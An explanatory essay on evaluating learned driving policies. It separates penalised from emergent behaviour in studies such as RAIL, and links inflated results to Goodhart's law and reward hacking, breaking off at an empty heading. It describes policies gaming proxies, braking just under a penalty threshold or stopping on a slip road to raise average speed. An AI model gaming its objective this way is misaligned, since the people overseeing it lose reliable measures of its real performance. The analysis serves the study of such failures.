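# Penalised and emergent behaviour in the evaluation of learned driving policies

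## What is the difference between a penalised behaviour and an emergent one?

A driving policy is a learned rule, usually a neural network, that turns what a vehicle observes into acceleration and steering. Researchers train such policies mostly in simulation, since learning by trial and error takes far more driving than anyone could safely do on real roads. They commonly penalise the policy for every collision, every hard brake and every departure from the road. These events are also the easiest to count when evaluating the policy. A low count shows that the penalties worked, but it is harder to tell whether the car also drives more safely in general. That depends partly on which behaviours the researchers penalised during training and which they did not.

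### One car on one stretch of road

*Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues, 2020) bases its experiments on recordings from a traffic research project called NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation). The recordings cover 45 minutes of driving, sampled ten times a second, on 640 metres of US Highway 101 in Los Angeles, with five main lanes and a sixth for joining and leaving. The simulator picks a moment from the data and places every vehicle at its recorded position, heading and speed. The policy then controls one car. At each timestep, it receives a list of numbers, including the distance to the car ahead, the offset within the lane and the readings of 20 simulated laser beams. It returns an acceleration and a turn rate, and the simulator moves the car forward by one timestep. One such run is called a rollout, and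 at ten steps a second, a 20-second rollout contains 200 decisions. In the simplest arrangement, log replay, the other cars repeat their recorded paths whatever the policy does.

One of the two main ways to train the policy is imitation learning, which uses the recorded drivers as examples. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, adjusts the policy to make the human's recorded action as probable as possible in each recorded situation. With this method, a small error can put the car in a situation no recorded driver faced, where the policy has no example to follow and makes a larger error. This mismatch between the situations in training and those in use is called covariate shift.

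In reinforcement learning, the policy drives and each step receives a score, called the reward. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward, E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between zero and one, makes later rewards count for less. A penalty is a negative term in that sum, added each time a specified event occurs. To specify an event, a programmer has to write a test that the simulator can run at every step, and the penalty depends only on the result of that test.

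### How a simulator detects a crash

*Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator with simple tests for collisions and for leaving the road. The simulator starts from recorded city driving and treats each vehicle as a rectangle viewed from above. Two vehicles collide if their rectangles overlap in the same timestep. The result is only yes or no, so a scrape in a car park, a motorway crash and being hit from behind all count the same. For the off-road test, the map gives every road edge a direction, and a vehicle is on the road if it is to the left of the edge and off the road otherwise.

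The simulator estimates acceleration from two consecutive states. If a car slows from 25 to 24.6 metres per second in a tenth of a second, its acceleration is −4 m/s². This counts as a hard brake, because Bhattacharyya and colleagues set the threshold at −3 m/s². They register a collision when the distance to the nearest vehicle reaches zero, and an off-road event when the car is at least 0.1 metres past the edge of the road.

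Other designers define violations differently. CARLA, an open-source simulator with detailed three-dimensional towns, measures how much of a vehicle has left the road. Its *FRoadMapIntersectionResult Struct Reference* defines this quantity as the percentage of the vehicle's box lying off the road. An older benchmark for the same simulator, described in *Driving Benchmark Performance Metrics*, has a default threshold of 0.3 for off-road infractions and counts a second infraction if the car stays in violation for another 20 frames. The same drive can therefore produce different infraction totals under different counting rules.

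In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and then tested them in CARLA. Training penalised a car for touching the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also records a violation when a car has crossed the line legally but has not fully entered the intersection by the time the light turns red. After inspecting 110 red-light violations, they estimated that about 84 per cent were of this second kind, and they suspect the mismatch in definitions is the cause. A training penalty and an evaluation measure can therefore have the same name but count different events if they use different tests.

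### Two senses of "emergent"

The driving literature uses "emergent" in two ways. A pattern may be called emergent because it arises from vehicles interacting, as a traffic jam does, and is hard to predict from any single vehicle. A behaviour may also be called emergent because the training objective has no term for it. Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2019) used both senses in their highway study, *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior*.

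A collision between two cars depends on what both of them do, so it is emergent in the first sense. If the designer subtracts a point for every collision, it is also penalised, and therefore not emergent in the second sense. Only the second sense is useful for evaluation, because someone reading a falling number needs to know whether training directly targeted it.

Behaviour at stop signs can be emergent in both senses. Sisask and colleagues trained a policy by self-play, with copies of it driving all the moving cars in a scene. They included no penalty for crossing a stop line because their map stores stop and yield lines as one kind of object, yield signs are much more common in Tartu, and they wanted cars to stop there only when giving way. CARLA still counts stop-sign violations, and the researchers watched recordings of 117. In 62 per cent, there was no other vehicle at the junction,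 or none the car had to interact with. In 24 per cent, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the other 14 per cent, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The policy had mostly learned to give way without a rule for it, but it had not learned to stop at empty junctions.

The collision penalty is the most likely cause of the giving way, because a car that pulls out in front of another gets hit. A behaviour is "emergent" in the second sense if no term refers to it, even if the penalties influenced it. A penalty on hard braking, for example, might lengthen the gaps between cars although no term refers to gaps.

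Behaviour that ends the run is a borderline case, but it belongs with the penalised behaviours even when no reward term penalises it. Many training set-ups end the run when a car crashes, and the car then collects no further reward. As long as the rewards ahead are positive on balance, ending the run lowers the car's total reward. Sisask and colleagues penalised every collision, and for cars with a high enough collision coefficient, a collision also ended the run.

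### When the penalty and the measure are the same test

Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues (2024), in *IGDrivSim*, provide a case of complete overlap. Their subject was the imitation gap, the trouble that arises when a car learns from human drivers who perceived the road differently. They widened the gap on purpose, for instance by letting the policy observe only a circle of four or six metres around the car, or by hiding each other vehicle at random 70 per cent of the time. They then compared plain behavioural cloning with cloning plus a small dose of reinforcement learning, weighted 1 to 0.05. The reward came from Waymax:

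rₜ = −1 if the car overlaps another vehicle at step t, and a further −1 if it is off the road at step t.

A car that spends two seconds off the road loses 20 points. The evaluation measured how often the car overlapped another vehicle and how often it was off the road, both per step and as the share of scenes in which each happened at least once.

With full observation, both counts fell modestly, the share of scenes with a collision from 22.24 to 21.17 per cent and the share with an off-road event from 7.78 to 6.69 per cent. With the four-metre circle, the off-road share fell much further, from 7.18 to 4.28 per cent, while the collision share hardly changed (24.30 to 24.25 per cent). The third measure was the distance between the car's path and the recorded human's. No penalty depends on that distance, but the cloning half of the objective trained the policy to repeat the human's actions,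 so this measure is not independent of training either.

The overlap does no harm for the question the study asked. Grislain and colleagues wanted to show that a better policy existed than cloning alone could find, and fewer penalised events are enough to show that. They also call the result a "significantly safer policy", which is a larger claim. The two counts support it only to the extent that safety consists of avoiding the events they count. In some of the rollouts they watched, the policy with penalties braked heavily when road lines or other vehicles came into view, whereas human drivers had anticipated them and slowed more smoothly. Neither the reward nor the results table included braking, so there is no figure for how often this happened.

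The study used 152,808 scenarios for training and reported results on 44,097 others from a separate validation set. Testing on held-out data guards against a policy that has merely fitted itself to its training scenes, but it does not make the measures themselves held out. A held-out measure is a quantity that played no part in training or in choosing among trained policies. Collisions are still a penalised measure when they are counted on new scenes, and lane changes could be a held-out measure even when they are counted on the training scenes. If a team trains ten policies and keeps the one with the fewest hard brakes, hard braking is no longer a held-out measure, even if the reward never included it.

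Crossing what the training acted against with what the evaluation counted gives four cases.

| | Measured | Not measured |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained against** | Collisions in the study by Grislain and colleagues: one point off per step, and reported as a rate | Acceleration above 3 m/s² in the study by Sisask and colleagues: a charge at every such step in training, but no count in the CARLA benchmarks |
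| **Not trained against** | Driving past a stop sign in the study by Sisask and colleagues: no penalty, but CARLA counts it | Heavy braking in the study by Grislain and colleagues: noticed in some rollouts, with neither a penalty nor a count |

The same behaviour can fall into different cells in different studies. The 2019 highway study both penalised and counted hard braking, while Grislain and colleagues did neither. They could have moved it into the "measured" column by running a threshold test on their existing rollouts, without retraining anything.

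### What the field reports

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) lists the reward terms, stopping conditions and evaluation measures in about 100 papers that used CARLA. Comparing these lists shows that evaluations often measure behaviour that was already penalised in training. Seventy-two papers penalise collisions. Thirty-five report a collision rate, and 26 of these also penalise collisions. Six of the other nine end the run at a collision. In the remaining three, according to the lists, training neither penalised collisions nor ended the run when one occurred. The lists depend on what each paper disclosed and how the reviewers classified it, so the exact counts may be somewhat off, but not by enough to change the overall pattern.

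The most common measure is the reward itself, which 54 papers report as a result. It overlaps completely with the training objective, because the evaluation adds up the same terms that training maximised. The second most common is the success rate, reported by 44 papers, which is the share of runs or routes completed without failure. Every collision that ends a run lowers this rate, so it is only partly separate from the collision penalty.

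Comfort shows the opposite pattern. Twenty-one papers penalise large or abrupt steering, but none of the measures shared by at least five papers covers steering, so the effect of this fairly common penalty is mostly not reported in a comparable form. Delavari and colleagues counted 95 different measures across the literature, which could support wider evaluation. One paper, for example, used the standard deviation of steering to judge smoothness. But most of the 95 appear in fewer than five papers, which leaves little to compare a new policy against.

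## How did the study that drew the distinction measure its policies?

The distinction comes from the 2019 highway study by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, who wanted to fill a virtual motorway with human-like drivers so that developers could test autonomous vehicles on it. Their method, Reward Augmented Imitation Learning (RAIL), trains a policy to resemble recorded drivers and penalises it for colliding, leaving the road and braking hard. They reported counts of these three behaviours separately from lane changes, gaps and speeds, which RAIL does not penalise.

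### Learning from a critic

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, the method on which RAIL builds. GAIL trains two neural networks, the policy and a critic, against each other. The critic receives a situation and the action a driver took in it, and returns a score. Training adjusts the critic to score human driving high and the policy's driving low. The policy's reward at each step depends on the critic's score, so the reward rises as the policy's driving becomes harder to tell from a person's. The policy also drives in the simulator throughout training, so its training includes the consequences of its own mistakes, which behavioural cloning does not allow.

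In the version used for RAIL, the two networks pull in opposite directions on one quantity:

min over π, max over D: E_human[D(s, a)] − E_policy[D(s, a)]

Here π is the policy, s is the situation, a is the action and D(s, a) is the critic's score. Each E is an average over situations and actions, one for those the human drivers produce and one for those the policy produces. The critic is trained to widen the gap between the two averages, and the policy is trained to close it. If the policy drove exactly as the humans do, the gap would be zero for any critic.

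The critic's inputs affect which behaviours count as untrained. In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation* (Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues, 2018), the critic receives everything the policy observes plus the policy's action. The observations include the laser readings, the lane position, the car's speed, the time gap to the car ahead, and yes-or-no indicators for a collision, for being out of lane and for moving backwards. Real drivers on this road seldom collide, so a critic can learn to give a low score whenever the collision indicator is on. GAIL can therefore discourage collisions even without a hand-written penalty.

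The critic also evaluates each timestep with no memory of earlier ones. It can detect that a car is following too closely, but not that it has changed lanes four times in 20 seconds.

### One policy for a hundred cars

Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017) were the first to apply GAIL to these highway recordings, in *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*. The policy controlled one car while the rest mostly replayed their recorded paths. A policy trained this way works less well when it drives many cars at once, because its neighbours are then copies of itself, which move slightly differently from the recorded humans it trained with. This brings back covariate shift, and one car's small error can disrupt the cars around it.

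The 2018 study by Bhattacharyya and colleagues addressed this with parameter-sharing GAIL (PS-GAIL), which they later used as the baseline for RAIL. A single network drives all the controlled cars and learns from their combined experience, but each car can act differently because it receives its own observations. Training began with few cars, added ten every 200 iterations, and ended with a phase that used 100 cars. The method assumes that all drivers have the same abilities and goals, and that each driver's reward does not depend on what the others do. The researchers called these assumptions idealisations because, for example, real vehicles accelerate differently and some drivers care more than others about a smooth ride.

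When the policies controlled many cars at once, PS-GAIL stayed closer to the recorded trajectories than single-vehicle GAIL did. It also produced fewer collisions, fewer hard brakes and less off-road driving, all of which the 2018 study called "emergent" measures. Kuefler and colleagues had used the same label a year earlier for these measures and for lane changes. The label was reasonable for PS-GAIL, because its reward came entirely from the critic. It fitted the 2017 study less well, because a collision or a departure from the road ended the run and the car lost its later rewards.

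Kuefler and colleagues also suggested combining the critic's reward with a hand-written one, for instance to stop their policy from wavering between small left and right turns. RAIL used this general approach to penalise collisions, off-road driving and hard braking instead. Because these events were now penalised in training, the label "emergent" no longer suited them, and the 2019 study moved them into a separate category. The events and the simulator were the same as before, and only the training objective had changed.

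### The penalty term

RAIL adds one term to the objective:

min over π, max over D: E_human[D(s, a)] − E_policy[D(s, a)] + r · E_policy[1_U(s, a)]

U is the set of unwanted combinations of situation and action. The indicator 1_U is one when the policy's situation and action are in that set and zero otherwise, and r is the size of the penalty. The new term does not depend on the critic, so it affects only the policy. At each step, the policy is now rewarded for behaviour that the critic scores as human-like and penalised for any combination in U.

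Bhattacharyya and colleagues tried two versions of the penalty. The binary version applies in full once a car crosses a threshold, while the smoothed version starts earlier and increases linearly. Both depend on a constant R.

| Event | Binary penalty | Smoothed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | R when the distance to the nearest vehicle is zero | As in the binary version |
| Leaving the road | R at 0.1 metres or more past the edge | Starts when the car is within 0.5 metres of the edge and rises to R |
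| Hard braking | R/2 at an acceleration of −3 m/s² or below | Rises from zero at −2 m/s² to R/2 at −3 m/s² |

If several events happen in the same step, only the largest penalty applies. A car that leaves the road and hits another vehicle loses R, not 2R, and a car that is already off the road gets no further penalty for braking hard. Every vehicle in a collision is penalised, including one that another car has run into. The designers set a lower penalty for hard braking because they considered it less bad than a crash.

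Penalties are smoothed because a binary penalty arrives too late to be very informative. A car that drifts towards the edge for two seconds receives no penalty until it crosses the line, and the training algorithm then has to identify which of the previous 20 actions was at fault. In their 2020 review article, Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe the smoothed penalty as an advance warning that should make this easier. Smoothing also penalises a wider range of behaviour. A car that brakes at −2.5 m/s² receives a penalty of R/4, although the study does not define this as hard braking, and a car on the road but near the edge is also penalised.

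### What the penalty removes from the imitation

In the 2019 study, Bhattacharyya and colleagues also analysed the case where people themselves do some of the things in U, under the strict rule that the policy must never do anything in U. They proved that repeated training of critic and policy then converges to the permitted pattern of driving closest to the human pattern, measured by the squared difference in how often each combination of situation and action occurs.

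If the human drivers never do anything in U, the policy can in principle follow the rule and still match them exactly. If they sometimes do, the policy cannot reproduce that part of their driving, however long it trains. The researchers call this a truncation effect. Suppose the recorded drivers brake at −3 m/s² or harder in one step out of every 200, or about once in a 20-second run. A perfect imitation would brake that hard just as often, but a policy under the rule never would, and it would have to do something else at each of those steps.

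They expected the problem to be rare because the recorded drivers normally keep to the rule anyway, and gave the example that vehicles do not drive off the road. Hard braking fits that argument less well. When Kuefler and colleagues compared their best policy with the recordings, it came closest to the human figures on every emergent measure except hard braking, because it rarely took extreme actions. The recorded drivers evidently did brake hard at times. A policy that brakes hard less often than they did would then be imitating them poorly, even though having fewer unwanted events looks like a success. It would also make the simulated traffic easier than real traffic for the autonomous vehicle under test.

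The proof assumes networks that can represent any function and a critic that is optimal at every iteration, and the researchers noted that these conditions may not hold exactly in practice. Their experiments also used a finite penalty instead of an absolute ban, so a policy could still brake hard when the critic's score outweighed the penalty. Truncation in the experiments therefore only discouraged hard braking, and the smoothed penalty extended this to milder braking.

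### The test on Highway 101

The Highway 101 recordings consist of three consecutive 15-minute sections. Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained on the first section and tested on the other two. A later revision of their review adds that the sections differ in traffic density and conditions.

In each test rollout, copies of the policy replaced 100 recorded vehicles for 20 seconds, so the same network made 20,000 decisions per scene. This is a harder test than log replay around a single car, because an error by one copy changes the situation its neighbours face.

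Before the final test, the researchers trained three policies for each setting they wanted to compare and kept the one that performed best over 10,000 rollouts in the training environment. They also searched for the best value of R between 0 and 5000, and chose 2000 for the binary penalty and 1000 for the smoothed one. At those values, braking at exactly −3 m/s² incurs a penalty of 1000 under the binary version and 500 under the smoothed one. The effect of these penalties depends on how large the critic's scores are.

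The study does not specify what "best" meant in either choice. The three penalised counts and the distance from the recorded trajectories are obvious candidates. If the researchers chose by one of those, lane changes and time gaps remained held-out measures. If they chose by overall resemblance to human traffic, lane changes and time gaps may have influenced the choice, and the good results on them are less surprising. PS-GAIL has no R to tune, so the search also gave RAIL more candidate policies than its baseline had. Reporting the final results on later recordings removes some of that advantage, because a policy that did well on the training scenes by chance should lose its lead on new ones.

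### Three levels of measurement

Bhattacharyya and colleagues sorted their measures into three levels and present all the results only as charts. Their description makes the direction of each difference clear, but they do not give its exact size.

The first level is trajectory error. Each simulated car has a recorded human counterpart that started from the same place at the same speed, and the error is the typical distance between the two after a given time:

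RMSE(t) = √[ (1/m) Σ (vᵢ(t) − v̂ᵢ(t))² ]

Here vᵢ(t) is the recorded value for trajectory i at time t, v̂ᵢ(t) is the simulated one, and m is the number of trajectories. The study calculates this separately for position, lane offset and speed. RAIL had lower errors than PS-GAIL throughout the 20 seconds, and the smoothed penalty did better than the binary one.

This result is useful, but both methods train the policy to resemble the recorded drivers, so the measure is close to the objective. According to the same study, two very similar traffic scenes can look quite different after a few seconds because small differences grow. Even a second human in the same car would drift away from the recording, so a realistic driver could not be expected to reach zero.

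The second level covers collisions, hard braking and off-road driving. RAIL had less of all three than PS-GAIL, and the smoothed version significantly reduced off-road driving and hard braking, the two events whose penalties it smooths. These measures overlap almost completely with what was penalised in training. The 2018 study counted a car as off the road only when it was more than one metre past the edge. If the 2019 study kept that definition, the penalty also covered every off-road step in the results.

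The researchers acknowledged this, writing that it could be argued that the improvement "can be attributed directly to penalizing via reward augmentation". They did not claim that these counts were worthless, and a simulated motorway with fewer implausible crashes is plainly better for their purpose.

The third level consists of the average number of lane changes per vehicle, the average time gap and the distribution of speeds across all vehicles. The time gap is the spacing to the vehicle ahead in seconds, so a car travelling at 25 metres per second and 50 metres behind another has a gap of two seconds. RAIL came closer to the human recordings than PS-GAIL on all three, and the most common speed in the simulated traffic also moved towards the human one. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call lane changes and time gaps "truly emergent" because RAIL's formulation does not explicitly model them.

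### What the emergent results add

A policy could easily avoid penalties for crashing or braking hard by staying far behind the car in front, never changing lanes and driving very slowly, but it would be useless as a model of human drivers. Its average gaps, lane changes and speeds would reveal this behaviour. The third-level results are therefore good evidence that RAIL did not lower its penalised counts in this way, and more direct evidence than anything in the first two levels.

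Speed and time gap are weaker evidence of an independent improvement because both are among the critic's inputs, so the imitation half of the objective was already pushing them towards the values seen in human driving at every step. Lane changes are better evidence, because the critic receives one timestep at a time and cannot count them. But PS-GAIL also learns from a critic, so the critic alone does not explain why RAIL came closer to human driving. The penalties probably explain the difference, perhaps together with the search for R.

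It is less certain how the penalties did this. In the 2020 review, Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that penalties help the policy explore by keeping it away from bad situations, such as those that could lead to a collision. This is plausible, since the recordings contain almost nothing for a car to imitate once it has left the road. But the effect could also be more mechanical. A car that strays off the road may cross several lane markings on the way, and a collision can slow the cars behind it. Removing those events would bring lane changes and speeds closer to the human figures even if ordinary driving had not changed, and the emergent results would partly repeat the penalised ones. Counting lane changes only in rollouts without a penalised event would help separate the two explanations, but the study does not report such a count.

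Two of the three emergent measures are averages, which can hide differences between cars. If half the cars tailgate and the other half leave very long gaps, the average gap may still match the human one. In this study, the cars are more likely to differ too little. One network drives every car, so the study's analysis predicts that the policy learns a blend of the different drivers in the recordings, and the researchers list the lack of distinct driving styles as a limitation. The third measure, the speed distribution, is more informative because it compares the whole spread of speeds.

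None of the three measures safety, and the study does not claim that they do. Time gap comes nearest, because a longer gap gives a driver more time to react. But the study scores it by closeness to human driving, so a policy that kept longer and safer gaps than people do would score worse. The emergent results support the claim that adding the penalties made the traffic more realistic in three respects that the penalties did not cover.

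### What the 2020 review left out

A year later, Bhattacharyya and colleagues published a review article that presents RAIL again, but without the third level. Its 2020 text describes two kinds of measure, trajectory error and "undesirable traffic phenomena", and reports only those two for RAIL. It gives no results for lane changes, time gaps or speed distributions. It also omits the lane-change result that Kuefler and colleagues had reported for a single vehicle, although it describes the rest of that experiment at some length.

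The caption to the review's chart of the three events still states that they are explicitly penalised. But the main text presents the lower counts as further illustration of the "superior performance" of PS-GAIL and RAIL, and it drops the remark that the penalties could account for the reductions. The abstract says that the methods generate "realistic, emergent behavior in the traffic flow" arising from interaction between drivers. That is defensible if "emergent" means only that a pattern arises from interaction, but the review reports no measure for RAIL that is emergent in the sense that matters for evaluation. It reports only RAIL's trajectory error and counts of the three events that its penalties were written to reduce.

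## Why does a penalised measure overstate success?

A count of collisions or hard brakes can fall exactly as reported while the policy becomes less safe than the fall suggests, because nobody counts all the harm a car can do. It helps to write the total as two parts:

H = h · C + U

C is the rate of the events the researchers count, such as hard brakes per thousand kilometres, and h is the average harm associated with each event. U is all the remaining harm, including near misses and crashes between other cars that had to swerve around the policy's car. The researchers do not know C exactly either. They measure it over a limited number of rollouts, so their measurement is C plus some noise.

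A penalty pushes C down and has no term for U. What happens to U depends on how the two are linked. Suppose training changes the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, by a small step of size η in the direction that reduces C fastest. To a first approximation, U then changes by

ΔU ≈ −η (∇U · ∇C)

∇C and ∇U list how strongly each weight affects C and U, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the sum is positive, the changes that reduce hard braking also reduce U, the remaining harm. This happens when a car learns to keep a longer gap, which prevents both hard brakes and near misses. If the sum is zero, U stays the same. If it is negative, U rises, as when a car avoids a hard brake by driving through a red light.

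In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) used a general model in which an agent works for a person who cares about L features of the world. The agent's reward covers only J of them, and resources are limited. They derived the conditions under which endlessly optimising the J rewarded features makes the person's total utility arbitrarily low. Scarcity matters because the agent can improve the rewarded features by running down the others. A car faces similar trade-offs, since road space and time are limited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the person can do better by letting the reward refer to all the features, or by revising it as the agent goes along.

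The formula shows four ways a low reading can mislead. Events can move from C to U with hardly any change in the driving. The policy can cause new harm that belongs to U. The reading can be lower than C by chance. Finally, h can rise, so that each remaining event is associated with more harm than before.

### Goodhart's law

These are all related to an observation the economist Charles Goodhart made about British monetary policy in 1975. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now usually quote it as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

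*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants. In the regressional variant, selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. In the extremal variant, optimisation leads to unusual conditions where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. In the causal variant, someone intervenes in a way that changes that relationship. In the adversarial variant, a second party responds to the measure. This variant includes the "cobra effect", named after a story from colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

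A training penalty creates the same kind of incentive as the cobra bounty. The policy can exploit it without intending to, because training keeps changes that raise the reward, whether or not the designer had them in mind. The variants of Goodhart's law often occur together, as Manheim and Garrabrant note, and they do not correspond one to one with the four ways a low reading can mislead.

### Braking just below the threshold

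In an invented example, a policy brakes harder than −3 m/s² on 20 occasions in a set of test scenes, 18 of them at −3.4 m/s². After training with a penalty, it brakes at −2.9 m/s² on those 18 occasions and as before on the other two. The count of hard brakes falls by 90 per cent, from 20 to 2, although the braking on the 18 occasions is only about 15 per cent gentler.

A car travelling at speed v and slowing at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. From 20 m/s (72 km/h), it needs 58.8 metres at the old rate and 69.0 metres at the new rate. At the new rate, it is still moving at 7.7 m/s (about 28 km/h) at the point where it would previously have stopped.

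Whether this is worse depends on when the car starts to brake, but the count is 2 either way. If the car starts half a second earlier than before, it stops in the same place and gives its passengers a smoother ride. If it starts at the same moment as before, it needs ten extra metres to stop, which it may not have.

A penalty that applies in full at a threshold encourages this kind of change. Braking at −2.99 m/s² instead of −3.01 avoids the whole penalty, while braking at −3.1 instead of −5 avoids none of it. The incentive is therefore strongest for correcting the mildest offences and weak for correcting the hardest braking, which is probably more dangerous. A penalty that rises gradually, like RAIL's smoothed one, weakens this incentive, but counting offences with a sharp threshold can still exaggerate the improvement.

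Collision counts have a threshold too, at a distance of zero. A car that used to scrape its neighbour and now misses it by five centimetres no longer adds to the count. That is an improvement, but a much smaller one than the change from "collision" to "no collision" implies.

The closest category in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme is metric manipulation, a causal variant in which someone changes the measure without affecting the goal. Their example is a teacher who alters pupils' grades, which doesn't improve their learning. The braking example is less extreme because the car does drive differently, but by less than the count implies.

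### Harm that moves somewhere else

A policy can also reduce the counted events by doing something that nobody thought to count. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) set up situations in which this could happen. In one of their traffic simulations, cars join a motorway from a slip road. A learned policy controls the acceleration of the joining cars. Simulated human drivers travel as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car ahead. The researchers wanted short journeys and little acceleration, which they called the true reward, but they trained the policy on a proxy reward that replaced journey time with average speed.

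Small networks learned to join the motorway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop on the slip road. This raised the average speed, because the cars on the motorway greatly outnumbered those waiting to join and no longer had to make room for them. It also raised the average journey time, because the stopped cars made no progress. A stopped car's speed cannot fall below zero, which limits how much it can lower the average speed, but its journey time can grow without limit.

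Pan and colleagues built nine proxy rewards for four kinds of task: traffic, an epidemic, blood-sugar control and a video game. In five cases, policies with more capacity or finer control did worse on the true reward. In four of those, the drop was sudden, because a slightly larger network switched to a different way of driving or governing. Three of these sudden drops were in traffic. When a traffic policy was given finer control of its acceleration, the proxy reward stayed roughly the same while the true reward fell, so anyone who saw only the proxy would have missed the decline.

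These results show that displacement can happen in simulated traffic, but not how common it is, because the researchers chose proxies they knew to be flawed. The rewards also concerned traffic flow, and none was a simple collision penalty.

One of their categories, however, applies directly to penalised driving. A scope error occurs when the proxy covers only part of the relevant area, as when a city monitors speeds on its motorways and thereby pushes congestion into local streets. Counting only the policy's own hard brakes is similarly narrow, because it misses cases where the car pulls out late and forces the driver behind to brake hard.

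This is close to the cobra effect, because in both cases the incentive changed something that had previously been constant. The people who set the bounty had assumed that the supply of wild cobras was roughly fixed. Similarly, average speed is a fair guide to journey times as long as nobody parks on the slip road.

### Choosing the best-looking policy

A reading can also be too low because it was selected as the lowest of several, even if the policy has not exploited anything. Suppose a team trains three policies that each collide in exactly 1.0 per cent of rollouts. The team tests each policy on about 2,500 independent rollouts, which gives a typical error of 0.2 percentage points, and keeps the one with the lowest reading. On average, the lowest of three such readings is 0.85 typical errors below the true rate, so the team would report about 0.83 per cent. With ten equally good policies,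 the lowest reading would average 0.69 per cent, and with a hundred, 0.50 per cent.

This overstatement is an example of the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a basketball team that picks its players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate may not be the best player.

In practice, some policies really are better than others, and part of the winner's lead is genuine. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for that part. If true quality X and error Z are independent and normally distributed, then on average

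true lead = observed lead × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where Var is the variance, the square of the typical spread. If the true collision rates of the three policies typically differ from their average by 0.1 points and the readings are off by 0.2, the fraction is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04), or one fifth. The best-looking policy will then read about 0.19 points below average, and only about 0.04 points of that will be real.

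Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable, because any inexact measure will diverge from the goal among the highest scorers. *Embedded Agency* describes it as apparently the easiest variant to beat, by using Bayes' rule. These views are compatible, because a team that cannot remove the errors from its readings can still lower its estimate of the winner's lead if it knows roughly how large those errors are.

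An easier remedy is to test the chosen policy again on scenes that were not used to choose it. The new error is independent of the old one, so in the example the reading will average 1.0 per cent again. But if the team switches to a different policy because of the new readings, those scenes have become part of the selection and the bias returns.

Testing on new scenes does not correct the other three problems. A car that has learned to brake at −2.9 m/s² will also do so on roads it has never seen, and a policy that has learned to wait on one slip road may well wait on others. If training has broken the connection between hard braking and crashes, new scenes do not restore it.

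### When the indicator stops tracking the harm

Hard braking does little damage in itself. Researchers count it as a surrogate, a frequent event that they take as a sign of crash risk among human drivers. Suppose people mostly brake hard because they followed too closely or noticed something late, habits that can also cause crashes. A policy that reduced its hard braking by avoiding these habits would probably crash less. But a policy could also reduce its hard braking by braking too gently in emergencies. Crashes would then become more frequent as hard braking became rarer, so h, the harm that goes with each hard-braking event, would rise.

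*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in terms of a correlation that breaks down under training. The definition starts from a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if training on that proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy earns.

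One test of the definition used the slip-road problem. With human-like driving, higher average speeds clearly went with shorter journeys, but training on the proxy broke that correlation. The true reward, in thousands, was −2.28 for the human-like policy and −57.38 after training on the proxy, about 25 times worse. A policy trained directly on the true reward reached −0.93, so it was possible to improve on the human-like policy, but training on the proxy did not do so.

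Pan and colleagues had also found a negative correlation for the slip road. They measured it on policies in training, once near the start and once at the highest proxy reward, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues used a model of human drivers. The choice of drivers may explain the difference. Likewise, a correlation between hard braking and crashes in human traffic may not hold for a trained policy. In most of Pan and colleagues' other cases, the correlation was positive even when optimising the proxy produced the wrong behaviour, so a positive correlation is not enough to make a proxy safe to optimise.

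Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derived a limit on how much can go wrong. They compare the trained policy with a reference policy and measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy. If r is the correlation between the rewards and G is the gain in the proxy, the gain in the true reward is at least

r · G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²)

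χ² measures how much the trained policy's mix of situations and actions differs from the reference policy's. When the proxy has a strong correlation of 0.9 with the true reward and rises by one standard deviation, a χ² of 2 means the true reward must have risen by at least 0.46 standard deviations, but with a χ² of 10 it could have fallen by as much as 0.41. How far the policy has moved from ordinary driving therefore matters as much as how well the proxy originally correlated with the true reward.

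The formula does not apply if the policy enters situations that the reference policy never visits, because the two rewards need not be related there. This is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. A human-like driver hardly ever stops indefinitely on a slip road, so we cannot tell from such drivers' data how good a guide average speed is when someone does.

Both groups proposed remedies. Laidlaw and colleagues penalised departures from the base policy's situations and actions, and their best version scored −1.15 on the slip road, better than the human-like policy. Liu and colleagues trained the policy against the worst true reward that would still fit the correlation, and it outperformed the earlier method in the worst case. However, they excluded runs from the worst-case score when a policy entered situations that the reference policy had never visited, and reported separately how common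 such situations were. The exclusion is understandable because the worst case there has no limit, but the proxy is also least reliable in those runs.

### How a gain turns into a loss

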